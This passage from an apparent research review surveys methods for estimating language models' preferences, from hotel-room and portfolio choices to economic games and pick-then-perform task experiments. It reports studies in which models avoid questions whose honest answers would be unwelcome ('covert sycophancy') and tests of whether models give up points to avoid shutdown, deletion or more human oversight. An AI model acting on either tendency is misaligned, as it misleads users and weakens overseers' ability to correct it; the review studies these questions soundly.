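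The models were choosing for someone else, so their choices may reflect guesses about what travellers want rather than the models' own preferences. Their choices changed when they had information about the user. When the researchers described a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. For a business traveller whose company was paying, its implied price for club access rose to more than HK$92,000. That amount is absurd, but a higher price makes sense for such a traveller, and the change suggests that the original figures partly reflected assumptions about an unknown guest.

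### Position bias and how to correct for it

Reusens and colleagues included a term for each room's position in their formula. Dividing that term by the effect of price gives a rough estimate of what position is worth. Llama would pay about HK$660 to HK$960 extra for a room simply because it came first, which is more than it would pay for the harbour view. Gemini would pay only HK$100 to HK$150 extra.

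Mazeika and colleagues argue that position bias is often a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and picked "A" again when they swapped the two. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. The fitted scores also predicted left-out choices better when the researchers averaged the two orders, which counts a model that always picks "A" as evenly split.

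This shows that position matters most when the options are close, but not that the model is indifferent between them. A model with a mild preference for the car would also answer "A" both times if its bias towards "A" were stronger than that preference, and averaging would then hide the preference.

Presenting options in both orders, which researchers call counterbalancing, and averaging the results can correctly identify the preferred option but make the preference look much weaker than it is. Suppose that option x has a utility 1 higher than option y, so that a model without position bias would pick x 73 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. If coming first adds 2 to an option's utility, the model picks x 95 per cent of the time when x comes first and 27 per cent of the time when it comes second, for an average of 61 per cent. Fitting a position term recovers the original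 gap of 1, provided that the bias adds the same amount in every comparison.

Counterbalancing the order of the options is enough if a researcher only wants to know which option a model favours. A position term is better for measuring the strength of a preference. Neither method can distinguish indifference from a preference that the model avoids expressing, so it also helps to let the model abstain.

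### Changes in wording and format

These remedies don't address the effect of wording. When Reusens and colleagues cut a mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the hotel club, its value to the models fell by almost half. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, its value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Part of this may be reasonable, since a guest might enjoy cocktails and sunsets. But a hotel could exploit the effect by writing longer descriptions, and a researcher who describes one outcome more fully than another may end up measuring the effect of the description instead of the model's values.

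The format of the answer matters too. In the opinion survey by Khan and colleagues, changes of format often outweighed the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ran a hiring test, in which models judged pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers made four changes to the procedure:

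- asking for a separate rating of each letter instead of a comparison
- changing the number of points on the scale
- asking for reasons before the rating
- casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Each change significantly shifted the ratings on at least three of the six cultural dimensions. Preferences about long-term and short-term thinking shifted under three of the four changes, while preferences about hierarchy shifted under only one.

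Mazeika and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside logs of software work. GPT-4o's scores stayed highly correlated across these versions, as did those of a smaller version of the model.

Both results can be right. A correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike will stay high even if many similar outcomes swap ranks. Two versions of the same cover letter are similar by design, and so are rescues of equal numbers of people in two countries. Forced choices are probably reliable when they show that a model prefers less poverty to a kayak. They are much less reliable for fine distinctions, such as those that determine the exchange rates between nationalities.

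### Is a stable ranking enough?

A ranking that survives changes of order and wording may still not be a value. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give good reason for this caution in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities, using 50 versions of the question and presenting each pair in both orders.

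The models showed clear preferences. They chose the higher number 70 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the model. They chose the name more common among babies born in 2020 in 65 to 75 per cent of cases, but the name more common among babies born in 1960 in only 34 to 42 per cent. They also tended to choose names that start with a vowel and, less reliably, names with soft, rounded sounds like those in the made-up word "bouba". When choosing between cities, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick names from mythology and reject names based on medieval trades.

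Blumer and colleagues also measured consistency by looking for the ranking that the fewest choices contradicted. When they took a majority vote across all 50 wordings, about 7 per cent of the choices between names contradicted the best ranking, as did 9 per cent for cities and 17 per cent for numbers. Consistency varied widely between wordings. A third of the choices contradicted the best ranking when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy", compared with only 0.2 per cent when it was asked which number it would "put first".

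The most consistent ranking of numbers in the experiment was probably not a preference, because a model asked which number to put first will most likely sort them. The ranking would still score nearly perfectly on both held-out predictions and cycle counts.

A preference for higher numbers is general and influences a model's outputs, so it meets part of the definition of a value. But it is hard to see as a consideration about what is good or preferable. Betley and colleagues would exclude it because they require principles that are not arbitrary. The preference for recent names is harder to classify, since it may only be a sensible guess about what parents like today.

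Models can also pick up a preference from choices that don't show one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would take 12 over 11 whichever currency it was, so this doesn't show that they like Tenits better. The models still tended to favour Tenits in their own choices. If models do something similar with the human choices described in their training data, a stable ranking may reflect patterns in that text that nobody had a reason for.

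The content of a ranking matters at least as much as its consistency. Mazeika and colleagues rated their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and found that more capable models tended to score outcomes lower when that power was coercive, with exceptions. This pattern is better evidence of a value than a low rate of cyclic preferences, because a single consideration about what is good helps explain many separate choices.

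Changing what the numbers in a question represent can help show why a model chooses them. If it picks higher numbers when they are prizes and lower ones when they are debts, it is responding to what they represent. If it picks higher numbers in both cases, it is just favoring higher numbers. A consistent ordering of described outcomes lets a researcher predict how the model will answer more questions of the same kind. It doesn't establish that the model would give up anything to bring those outcomes about, since it gives up nothing by picking "A".

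## Preferences estimated from decisions under risk and in economic games

A choice is more informative when every option has a drawback. For example, treating a patient who may be healthy risks a needless prescription, while waiting risks missing an infection. Economists have long used decisions about insurance, investments and sharing money to estimate how people weigh such drawbacks, and researchers now do the same with language models. Most of the choices given to models are still hypothetical, with no real patients or money involved. But a model that advises people on such decisions has to weigh the drawbacks somehow, and estimating how it does so lets users check whether they would weigh them the same way.

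### Missed diagnoses and false alarms

Yamin and colleagues estimated these weights for medical decisions. They described patients to four models and asked whether each patient had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or, for crying babies, colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from public patient data, and the other two sets came from probability models that clinicians had specified. The procedure goes like this:

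1. Describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has the condition.
2. In a separate query, give the same description and ask whether the model can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If it answers "No" to the first question, count that as deferring.
3. Give unknown costs to a missed case (M), a false alarm (F) and a deferral (D). If the model's probability is p, a positive diagnosis has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, a negative one costs p × M, and deferring costs D.
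4. Find the costs that best explain the decisions, assuming that the probability of each action is proportional to e^(−expected cost).
5. Report only the ratios M/F and D/F, because the overall size of the costs can't be separated from the noise.
6. Work out the cheapest action for each patient under the fitted costs, and count how often the model took it.

Deferral makes the estimates more precise. Suppose that F is 1, M is 4 and D is 0.5. The model should rule out the disease when p is below 12.5 per cent, since 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, diagnose it when p is above 50 per cent, and defer in between. The upper switching point gives the loss from deferring relative to the loss from a false alarm, and the lower one then gives the loss from a missed case.

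The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the model chose the lowest-cost option. The first two results columns use costs the model stated when asked, either for the condition in general or for each patient. The other two use fitted costs. GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Minimal are the same OpenAI model with different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Stated in general | Stated per patient | Fitted | Fitted, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
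|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The fitted costs explain most of the decisions, but some of this consistency may be trivial because the models almost always deferred in some tasks. A very low cost of deferring would explain every decision of a model that always defers. GPT-5 Minimal scored 98.6 per cent on diabetes, a score that would be easy to reach if it nearly always made the same decision. A useful baseline would be the accuracy of always predicting each model's most common decision.

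The wording could also have encouraged deferral. A model asked whether it can make a decision may answer "No" because the evidence is limited, even if it does not treat a mistake as worse than a delay.

The last column is the most puzzling. The researchers took the probability that a model had given in one query and put it into the prompt for the decision. A doctor with fixed costs would decide the same way if shown her own estimate. But the models became more consistent and more decisive, and the fitted cost of deferral rose relative to that of a false alarm. Perhaps the models don't use a probability at all unless the prompt gives them one. In that case, the costs fitted to their ordinary decisions summarise their behaviour but aren't weights that the models apply.

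Random error in the stated probabilities is unlikely to explain any of these results. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, the typical cost ratio for ordinary decisions moved by no more than 2.5 per cent. Systematic error would be more serious, because an observer who is wrong about the system's beliefs will also infer the wrong costs from its choices.

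### Stated costs and prescribed costs

The weights that models stated for each type of error were a poor guide to their decisions. All four models tended to rate a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient did not reliably narrow this gap.

The researchers asked the models what the costs should be, and the general version of the question presented this as part of designing a system to support clinical decisions. The results therefore don't establish that the models can't describe their own objectives, since a model could give a good answer about medical practice and then fail to follow it. A hospital that relied on the stated costs would be misled in either case.

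Yamin and colleagues also prescribed costs in the prompt and fitted the ratios again. Most ratios moved in the right direction, but many undershot or overshot the target. The share that moved the wrong way was 12.5 per cent for GPT-5 High and 25 per cent for GPT-5 Minimal. DeepSeek R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often, and Llama 4 Scout's were the most likely to overshoot.

To test whether the fitted costs can predict how much a prompt will help, the researchers calculated how far each model's losses would fall if it kept its beliefs and adopted the prescribed costs perfectly. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers instead used the costs fitted to the decisions made after the prompt. This second figure is a check on the formula, not a forecast, because it is calculated from the decisions it is supposed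 to explain.

The models predicted to gain most from having accurate probabilities in the prompt did not gain more in practice. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was slightly negative, at −0.26, but rose to 0.75 once the researchers accounted for changes in how the models weighed mistakes. Giving a model better facts may therefore also change how it weighs mistakes.

### Risk and return

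Investments are convenient for studying attitudes to risk because two numbers can describe each option. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between portfolios, each with an expected annual return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter.

The odds between a model's two single-letter answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, whereas in a study of people the formula is an assumption about hidden mental processes. For seven open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for A and B directly, so they needed only one pass. For five commercial models, they relied mainly on repeated answers.

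To turn the scores into a measure of risk aversion, they assumed that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − r(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and r is risk aversion. An investor with an r of zero cares only about the expected return. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, and another has an expected return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. The riskier portfolio's expected return is 4 points higher, and its value of μ² + σ² is higher by 905 (1,369 − 464). An investor will choose the riskier portfolio if r is below 4/905, or about 0.0044.

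All twelve models were risk averse. Estimates of r ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. In this example, Qwen 3 8B would take the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 8B would take the safer one.

Before interpreting these numbers, we need to know whether the choices behave like preferences at all. Buchanan and Foster used six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores |
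|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the listed options | 0.76–1.00 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.00–0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a plainly worse third one appears | 0.12–0.92 |

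The models did very well on tests about the content of the portfolios and badly on tests about how they were presented. On the test that added a third portfolio, a score of 0.92 means the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed by about 17 per cent, while a score of 0.12 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

Choosing between identical portfolios by their position does no harm by itself, but the same bias can matter when the portfolios differ. Buchanan and Foster showed pairs of portfolios to the open-weight models in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both risk and return. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs that required a trade-off between the two, and in 42 per cent of pairs that the fitted formula rated as equally good. A model that does well on easy comparisons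 may therefore still be influenced by position in hard ones, where a user is most likely to want advice.

The estimates of risk aversion are also sensitive to wording, which is a serious problem for comparing models. Presenting the same portfolios in a compact format lowered the estimate for Ministral from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Ministral had been the most risk averse of the twelve models, but at the lower estimate it would narrowly choose the riskier portfolio in the example above. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Gemma 4 31B was much steadier, with estimates between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. Gemma 4 therefore seems to have a measurable attitude to risk in this task, while any description of Llama 3.1 8B's attitude would have to specify the wording used.

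In the main experiment, all twelve models answered without reasoning first. When the researchers asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before answering, risk aversion fell in two and rose in two, and the effect of an option's position grew stronger in all four. Llama 3.1 8B then had a 93 per cent chance of picking the first option when the choice was otherwise even. A preference measured from single-letter answers may therefore differ from the one behind a longer answer.

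### Recovering a known objective

Nobody knows the true risk aversion of an ordinary language model, so estimates of it can't be checked against a true value. Buchanan and Foster therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular level of risk aversion, adjusting the model until the gap between its scores for options A and B matched the gap their formula implied. They also trained it to ignore the position of the options and any irrelevant third option.

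The researchers trained one model with a target of 0.0001 and another with a target of 0.0045. On portfolios not used in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The method can recover a preference of this form when one exists. But the test was favourable, because the researchers fitted the same formula they had used in training. An ordinary model may follow a different rule, or several rules in different situations.

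Researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to recover a model's training objective from the text it writes. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz et al., 2024) applied this method to models trained to avoid toxic language. As with any behaviour, more than one reward will fit the text. For example, a reward that penalises cruelty and one that penalises a list of rude words both favour polite text. To tell them apart, a researcher needs text that the two rewards would score differently, such as a cruel message without any rude words.

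### Sharing money

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. A player who cares only about her own payoff keeps everything. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for players who also dislike inequality. With two players, it is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The player's own payoff is x and the other player's is y. The weight α measures how much she dislikes having less than the other player, and β measures how much she dislikes having more.

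Suppose she has £10 to divide, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Keeping £8 leaves her £6 ahead, so her utility is 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4. An equal split gives her 5, and keeping only £2 gives her 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8. Each pound she takes beyond an equal share widens the gap by £2, so she prefers an equal split whenever β is above 0.5.

An equal split therefore puts a lower limit on β but doesn't determine its exact value, and it gives no information about α. Changing the terms of the game can narrow the range. If the other player gains £3 for every pound she gives up, each pound closes the gap by £4, so she will give if β is above 0.25. Someone who gives on these terms but keeps everything in the ordinary game has a β between 0.25 and 0.5.

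Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), researchers at the US Federal Reserve, used this formula to study language models in allocation games. Most of the models favoured equal splits, and the fitted weights indicated a stronger aversion to inequality than people had shown in similar experiments. One reason for caution is that a model has no use for the money, whereas a person who gives away £5 in an experiment usually goes home with £5 less.

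The preference for equality was also easy to change. Hiding the social context moved choices towards the highest payoff. So did control vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it answers. Giving the model a persona had less effect.

The effect of hiding the social context has two possible explanations. If nothing indicates that the second amount belongs to another person, a model has no reason to reduce the gap between the amounts, and a person who sincerely values fairness would change her choice too. But the model may instead have learned that an equal split is the expected answer to anything that looks like a dictator game. Describing a real conflict of interest between two people in a form that doesn't resemble the game could separate these explanations.

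Researchers can use control vectors to alter whatever inside the model produces the equal splits. This doesn't establish whether the splits came from a concern for fairness or a learned convention, since the intervention could weaken either.

Cook and colleagues also tried to measure patience, using the economist John McCall's model of job search. A worker receives one wage offer at a time and must accept it or wait for another. Suppose each week brings an offer of either £400 or £600 a week, with equal probability, a job lasts forever, and the worker earns nothing while waiting. Turning down £400 is worthwhile only if the worker values a pound next week at more than 80 pence today, so a refusal reveals a minimum level of patience.

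The researchers could estimate patience from the models' decisions, but some responses did not fit any consistent set of preferences. For example, no level of patience would explain a worker accepting £400 but refusing £500 in the same situation. The models were also harder to steer in this task than in the allocation games. Equal splits may look like a stable preference partly because the allocation games are so simple.

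### Selfish or short-sighted?

When a game lasts several rounds, a player can look selfish because she fails to plan ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* therefore estimates both a player's preferences and how well she plans. It extends the inverse approach to games, where the value of an action also depends on what another player does.

Suppose two players each get 10 tokens per round and can contribute any number of them. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. If the second player copies the first player's previous contribution, the first player loses 0.6 tokens by contributing one more now but gains 0.8 in the next round. A selfish first player will therefore contribute if it plans ahead, but not if it considers only the current round.

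In a repeated game, a selfish player may contribute in order to benefit in later rounds. A generous player may contribute in the same round for a different reason, so the contribution alone reveals little about either player's values. The last round helps to separate them, because the selfish player stops contributing when there are no future rounds to benefit from, while the generous player continues.

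The study used this game and two others, one in which players contribute to reduce the risk of a shared loss and one in which they draw on a common resource that can collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the model played against a scripted partner whose rule appeared in the prompt. Stating the rule removed much of the uncertainty about the model's expectations of its partner, which could otherwise also explain its moves.

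The formula for preferences has four parts: the weight on money, the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings, the weight on inequality, and the weight on an environmental score. Unlike the Fehr-Schmidt formula, it treats being ahead and being behind as equally bad, and it allows for a player who likes inequality. A second set of numbers describes how the model turns preferences into moves:

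- how much it discounts later rounds
- how often it considers only the current round
- how reliably it picks the better moves
- how inclined it is to repeat its last move
- how often it picks at random

The researchers estimated both sets at once, using 500 scenarios for each game and repeating 100 of them ten times. The repeats help distinguish noise from preference, because a model with fixed preferences must be choosing with some randomness if its moves differ when the same scenario is repeated. If several combinations of preferences and planning fit the moves, the method reports that uncertainty instead of treating every poor move as evidence of selfishness.

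Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played the games with no persona and with personas describing 24 preference profiles. For example, a persona might care only about its own earnings, or equally about money and the environment. The estimated preferences broadly matched the instructions, although the match varied by model, game and preference type. This is useful evidence that the method detects real differences in what guides a model's moves.

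The researchers also gave the models fifteen sets of standard choice tasks, such as dividing money or paying to reduce carbon emissions, and fitted the same preference formula to the answers. The preferences estimated from these tasks did not consistently predict how the models played the games, but preferences and planning fitted to one game helped predict moves in the other two.

One interpretation is that the models' preferences change when several aims compete in the same decision. Another is that the tasks and the games measured different things. Some of the environmental tasks involved retiring European emission permits, while the games kept an environmental score in points. A model that values a stable climate has no obvious reason to value points, and converting permits and points to a common scale doesn't make them equivalent. The successful predictions between games also call for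 caution, because all three games reported money and environmental outcomes in the same way. A model with a consistent way of playing this kind of game could therefore appear to have stable values.

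## Choices the model has to carry out

A model that picks a hotel room or divides an imaginary £10 has nothing more to do once it has answered. Economists who study people try to avoid choices like this, because someone with nothing at stake may give whatever answer sounds best. For example, a woman choosing between a ticket for the opera and one for the cinema may say the opera because it makes her seem cultured. If the researcher will give her the ticket she names, that answer could mean missing an evening she would have enjoyed more. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if participants do best by choosing what they really prefer.

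Wang and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. In their experiments, a model has to do the task it picks, so a false answer leaves it with the task it likes less. The experiments involve no money, and the choice affects only which task the model does.

### Whether a task can be a cost

The reasoning works for people because they clearly care how they spend their evenings, but whether a model cares which task it does is in dispute. If it doesn't care, having to do the task gives it no reason to choose truthfully. There is a decent case that it doesn't, because a model doesn't get tired and has no other use for the time it saves by sorting 40 words instead of 80.

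However, work can matter to a choice without being a burden. A model may have learned in training to favour work that it does well or that people appreciate. It would then have a reason to pick that kind of work when it has to carry out its choice, and such a preference is enough to count as a value in the sense used here.

Researchers could test this by offering a model the same pairs of tasks twice, once as a hypothetical choice and once where it must do the task it picks. Different picks would suggest that the model takes the work into account. Identical picks would be harder to interpret, because the model may be indifferent to the work or may answer hypothetical questions truthfully. Wang and colleagues varied the tasks but always asked the model to do the work, so their results don't answer the question.

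Choices that a model has to carry out are useful even if the tasks are no burden to it. An assistant with a queue of requests may have to decide which to handle first, and picking a task and then doing it is much closer to that than choosing between hypothetical outcomes such as a kayak and less poverty. Wang and colleagues also argue that it matters less if a model realises it is being tested, because it has to do the task either way and it is seldom obvious which choice the researchers would approve of.

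### Tedious work

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments on 20 models from ten providers. The first experiment offered each task in two lengths. Its tedious tasks were sorting words, converting temperatures and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Its creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke versions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA.

For each model and task, the researchers fitted a curve to the probability of choosing the shorter version:

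P(shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T)

Here σ is the logistic function and T is the average number of tokens the shorter version requires. They averaged each curve over the range of lengths and subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. If a model chooses the shorter version 70 per cent of the time on tedious tasks and 45 per cent on creative ones, its score is 0.25.

The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the score rose steeply with capability (correlation 0.83). Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance in such a small group. More capable reasoning models chose both shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones, so a general preference for saving tokens is unlikely to explain these choices.

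A preference for avoiding mistakes is a more plausible explanation. Each extra temperature is another chance to make an error, and the prompt told the model not to show any working, whereas a metaphor can't be incorrect. The trend with capability counts somewhat against this explanation, since better models should make fewer mistakes, but they may also be better at anticipating them. Testing a very easy but dull task, such as copying out a list, would help to separate the effect of tedium from that of the risk of error.

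### Questions models would rather answer

In the second experiment, a model chose between two questions and then answered the one it picked. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from the website Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They added 20 questions based on what models write when they can choose any topic. Each of the 20 models wrote 20 pieces, and a language model invented questions that might have prompted them. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a casual question about what makes fungi so special.

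Nearly every model preferred what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept and to troubleshoot a problem came next. All 20 models gave low scores to requests for recommendations and ethical judgments. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, which means a model would choose the top category over the bottom one about 97 per cent of the time.

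Models chose the same kind of material in two quite different situations, which is good evidence of a general preference. But the leisure questions were the only ones in this comparison that a language model had written, and models may prefer such text. The researchers tried to disguise the questions' origin with casual grammar and odd capitalisation, which probably helped.

"Leisure" may also be the wrong word for this open-ended writing. When models could write about anything, a judge model classed 84 per cent of their pieces as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. The researchers then gave the models a terminal, web access and some "free time". Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A general taste for quiet reflection should have shown up in these activities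 too, so the models may instead share an idea of what a good essay looks like when nobody has set a topic.

To find out what else makes models choose or avoid a question, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 15 features across 514 questions, holding the others constant. The table shows four of them. The third column converts the score into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over a similar question at the lowest level of that feature. The last column shows how closely the 20 models agreed when labelling the feature, where 1 is perfect agreement.

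| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of picking it | Agreement on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% | 0.42 |
| Answering carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% | 0.57 |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% | 0.57 |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% | 0.82 |

The models' avoidance of unwelcome truths matters most to users. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, because a model can avoid displeasing people without flattering anyone, by answering someone else's question. The models preferred questions from people who sounded distressed, so they were not avoiding emotional subjects in general. But they could always choose another question, so their choices don't show whether they would soften the truth if the uncomfortable question were the only one.

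The labels make the size of the effect much less certain than its direction. The main analysis pairs each model's choices with its own labels. A model may label an honest answer unwelcome partly because it is reluctant to give one, in which case the −310 counts the same reluctance twice. The researchers largely removed this problem by repeating the analysis with the most common label among all 20 models, and the models still avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. However, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.64 across all features, and unwelcome truths were among the features on which they differed most.

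### Work from different occupations

The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments that OpenAI assembled to test what models can do. Wang and colleagues selected 180 tasks from nine sectors. Professional, scientific and technical services scored highest. Retail, finance and real estate had negative scores, with real estate the lowest.

The models agreed less about this work than about the Quora questions. The researchers calculated how similarly each pair of models ranked the options, with 1 for identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for the ten categories of question and 0.53 for the nine sectors, and a few pairs hardly agreed about sectors at all. Some of the agreement may concern something other than the sector, since a model that dislikes spreadsheets, for example, could seem to dislike finance.

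Position bias was also severe. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever occupational task came first by 964 Elo points, which means odds of 257 to 1 of choosing it over an equally preferred task. The researchers removed this effect from the preference scores but not from their count of cyclic choices. More capable models produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions, even after the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. For occupational tasks, the same exclusion shrank the correlation between capability and cycles to −0.25 across 13 models, which could be due to chance. The link between capability and coherence therefore extends to some choices that models have to carry out, but the evidence from occupational tasks is poor.

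### Where the preferences come from

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the aims of training do not explain them. Companies want assistants that will do dull work, and they have no obvious reason to teach a model to dislike real estate. This is a reasonable argument that nobody intended the preferences, but it is weaker evidence that training didn't produce them, because training often has unintended effects.

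The researchers suggest that covert sycophancy comes from training. Models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and people may give low ratings to answers they don't want to hear. Later training could then have removed the open flattery but left the avoidance. The aversion to tedium is not hard to explain either, since models learn from human writing, much of it by people who complain about dull work. The aversion to real estate is harder to explain.

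Researchers could learn more by testing models before and after each stage of training. Wang and colleagues had no access to base models, which have only learned to predict text, so they could not tell which preferences the models had before companies trained them as assistants.

*Social Priors* supplies a more direct test, because its researchers changed the training themselves. They wrote four sets of documents about the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI assistants. The sets differed in the main motive they gave to users, which was helping others, exploiting others, getting ahead legitimately or just finishing the task. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on each set. Then they gave every copy the same kind of pick-then-perform choice as Wang and colleagues, but varied who would benefit from the work:

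- a user who needs it
- a third party who will use it
- the model itself
- nobody, because no one will read it

The model could also get a free choice of what to do, or opt out. The two tasks in a pair always differed, and the same tasks appeared with different beneficiaries, so a preference for helping users could not come from users having better tasks. The researchers fixed the utility of opting out at zero, which gives the scores a reference point that most preference tests lack. They also corrected for tedium and position.

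The original model preferred helping a user to helping a third party by 1.57 units of utility, which means it would choose the user 83 per cent of the time if the tasks were otherwise equal. In the copies trained on documents about exploitative users, the gap fell to 0.15, and they would choose the user 54 per cent of the time. Their preference for helping a user over benefiting themselves also fell, from 2.82 to 0.90. The pattern was less clear when the researchers repeated the work with an OLMo model.

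Text about what users are like was enough to change whom the model preferred to help, without any reward for picking one task over another. Ordinary training text could therefore plausibly produce other unintended task preferences. But the change may be in the model's beliefs rather than its values. A model could care as much as before about helping decent people but now believe that few users are decent. The copies trained on text describing users as exploitative attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models.

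The list of beneficiaries follows earlier work by Anthropic, which also tests the task preferences of its own models and reports the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Wang and colleagues cite the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, and note that the findings cover only five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and harmless, so a preference for such tasks would mainly be evidence that the training had worked. A preference about difficulty or urgency would be more informative, because it is less obvious what the training should favour. Tests on so few dimensions could easily miss a preference such as an aversion to real estate.

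### Putting a price on a preference

A choice between two tasks shows which one a model favours, but not what the model would give up for it. One way to find out is to set up a trade-off. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told models to pick 1, 2 or 3 in a game and to maximise their points. Picking 3 earned the most points but came with a threat, such as deletion, shutdown, less computing power or more human oversight. In another version, there was no threat, and picking 2 earned the model free time.

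The researchers varied the severity of each threat from 0 to 10 and ran every prompt 50 times. They fitted a curve in which the log-odds of picking 3 are β₀ + β₁ × severity. The model is equally likely to take or refuse the points when the severity is −β₀/β₁. For example, if β₀ is 3 and β₁ is −0.5, the model usually takes the points until the severity reaches 6. A severity of 0 means no threat, so a model that still avoids 3 is probably reacting to a word such as "shutdown".

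Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six kinds of consequence, for a total of 48 combinations. Severity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of them, but the researchers found a coherent trade-off in only five (the paper's introduction gives a slightly lower share, equivalent to four). They found no trade-off at all in 26.

The lack of trade-offs is hard to interpret. A model that always takes the points may not mind being shut down, may not believe the threat, or may be following the prompt's instruction to maximise points. Disbelief would be justified, because the shutdown was only described in the prompt and never carried out. This makes the choices hypothetical, as this report uses the term.

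A model can respond to a described cost even when it has nothing to gain or lose. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models copied people's choice of an invented currency less when copying cost them more of the imaginary money.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, combined imaginary prices with real work. They first asked three Claude models, in several ways, what they would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often brought up consciousness and understanding. The researchers then built a simulated space with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to the assistant. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism. After touring all four, the model could move around and open letters freely. It replied to every letter it opened, so its choice of room also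 determined the kind of work it did.

In some sessions, the model could explore freely throughout. In others, after it had read four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins from a budget of 200, and entering the room with criticism cost 2. In a third kind of session, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. Each model had ten sessions of each kind. The table shows the average percentage of letters that came from the favourite room.

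| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 28 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 | 27 | 19 |

Without coins, the two newer models' paths matched their reports. Opus 4 began in its favourite room in nine of ten sessions and Sonnet 4 in all ten, and both read far more letters there than anywhere else. Sonnet 3.7 read about a quarter of its letters in each room, as expected from random choice.

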